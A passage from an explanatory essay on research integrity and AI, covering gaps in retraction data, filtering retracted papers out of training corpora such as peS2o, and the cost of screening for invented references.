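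Retraction data have gaps that better software can't close. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, told MIT Technology Review that people must compile an accurate database by hand, and that nobody has the resources for a complete one. Copies on preprint servers and personal websites may have no retraction notice. Tay notes in *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)* that systems can also miss a retraction when a user uploads the paper's PDF directly.

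The migraine paper has no journal to retract it. Oransky and others want AI tools to receive existing criticism as well, such as comments on PubPeer. For a paper deposited in a repository, a comment linked to its DOI might be the only warning available to a model.

### Filters and date limits for training data

Developers could use the same retraction lists to clean a training corpus. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* shows how many papers such a filter could remove. It matched the titles and years of 38,422 papers retracted before December 2022 against peS2o, a corpus of scholarly text, and estimates that 12,229 of them are in it. A hand check of 150 matches found 145 correct. For 79% of the retracted papers in the corpus, nothing else in it mentions the retraction, so a model trained on peS2o would be exposed to their claims but not to the corrections.

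Anyone with a list of retractions could find these papers the same way. Finding the papers that relied on them is harder. Of 3,001 papers the researchers checked in peS2o, only three still had a reference section, so a developer would have to trace the citations through an index. Deleting a retracted paper also leaves its claim in any later work that repeated it. A developer might do better to keep the paper with the retraction notice at the top, although a model could still learn the claim but not the retraction.

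A date limit is the crudest filter. A corpus that stopped in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, would contain little chatbot text. But it would lack four years of science and keep papers from older paper mills, and such papers were especially common in 2022. The limit would have to use registration dates, because the ghost-authored records could be mistaken for papers from 2020.

A developer could instead apply the limit only to unreviewed papers. That would exclude the migraine paper, but also every legitimate preprint since 2022. The loss might be tolerable in medicine but not in machine learning, because so much of that field's research appears first on arXiv.

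### Checking the claim itself

All of these checks rely on a paper's context, such as who wrote it or where it appeared. That context matters much less if somebody tests the paper's claim directly.

Checking a result without trusting its author is easiest in mathematics, where a proof assistant can check a formal proof regardless of who wrote it. Computational results are the next easiest. For example, Kim and colleagues published most of their checkers' verdicts on individual references, so readers can recalculate many of the error rates.

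Somebody would have to run a real trial to check the claim about the herbal extract. Suppose an honest trial would have an 80% chance of a positive result if the extract works and a 5% chance if it doesn't. A positive result would multiply the odds that the extract works by 16, which raises a 10% chance to 64%. A negative result would lower it to about 2%. Papers that copy the invented trial don't change the odds, however many there are. But few people will pay for a real trial to test an obscure upload.

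An editor checking a reported trial of an extract for preventing migraine can ask for the individual patient records, but a language model could invent those too. The editor therefore needs evidence that the uploader doesn't control, such as confirmation from the hospital or the ethics committee. Getting it might take days, whereas repeating the trial could take years. This check could show that the trial never took place, but not whether the extract works.

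An AI search tool can't repeat a trial, but it could show the user when nobody has repeated it. It could also audit a source before using it. When Gyevnár and colleagues tried this with datasets, the audit kept most of the false patterns out of the findings.

### Who pays for screening

Screening mistakes affect some authors more than others. Reference checkers are most likely to fail on translated titles, regional journals and very new papers, so they burden people who work in other languages or at the edge of a field. Rules against AI-assisted text would most affect non-native writers, who have the most reason to use AI help. An independent researcher whose paper is wrongly flagged may have no institution to help them appeal.

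Honest authors also make mistakes. Guillaume Cabanac, who built the Problematic Paper Screener, found that a paper in a dental journal had cited one of his preprints as a *Nature* article, with a DOI that led elsewhere. Naddaf and Quill report that the citation came from ChatGPT and that the journal corrected it. A co-author said the error did not affect the paper's conclusions.

Two former editors of medical journals, Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, argue in *The Lancet* that journals should retract any paper with an invented reference, because authors would check more carefully. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit, told Retraction Watch that a correction is more proportionate when one or two invented references are incidental to the findings. In his audit, 91% of the papers with invented references had only one or two. Topaz's approach seems fairer, since retraction would also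 remove sound results from use.

When readers have to sort reliable papers from unreliable ones themselves, each must repeat work that one editor could have done once. Most won't do it, and a patient who asks a chatbot about migraine can't do it. Models could do more of the sorting, but they depend on retraction notices and other metadata that somebody has to supply.

At present the burden falls mostly on publishers and volunteers. According to STM's *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), some publishers' integrity teams have grown from a handful of people to more than 100. STM's *Integrity Hub* charges publishers by the number of manuscripts they receive, and publishers may pass the cost on to authors and libraries. At conferences, the researchers who organise the reviewing check the flags. Wang and colleagues warn that safeguards often move work and errors from one group to another,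 and that adopting a safeguard doesn't show that it works.

Authors can check references with less effort than anyone else. Checking 40 references at two minutes each takes 80 minutes, and the author should have opened them anyway. Journals can then use software to send authors questions about doubtful entries, and reject a paper only after people have confirmed the problem. Open repositories need a lighter rule, because strict screening would exclude the people they exist to serve. They could accept most deposits but state clearly, on the page and in the metadata, that nobody has reviewed them.

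Somebody also has to pay for the shared lists and metadata that the later checks depend on. Companies that sell answers drawn from the literature have a reason to contribute, since Consensus needed such data to stop citing most of the retracted papers in its test.
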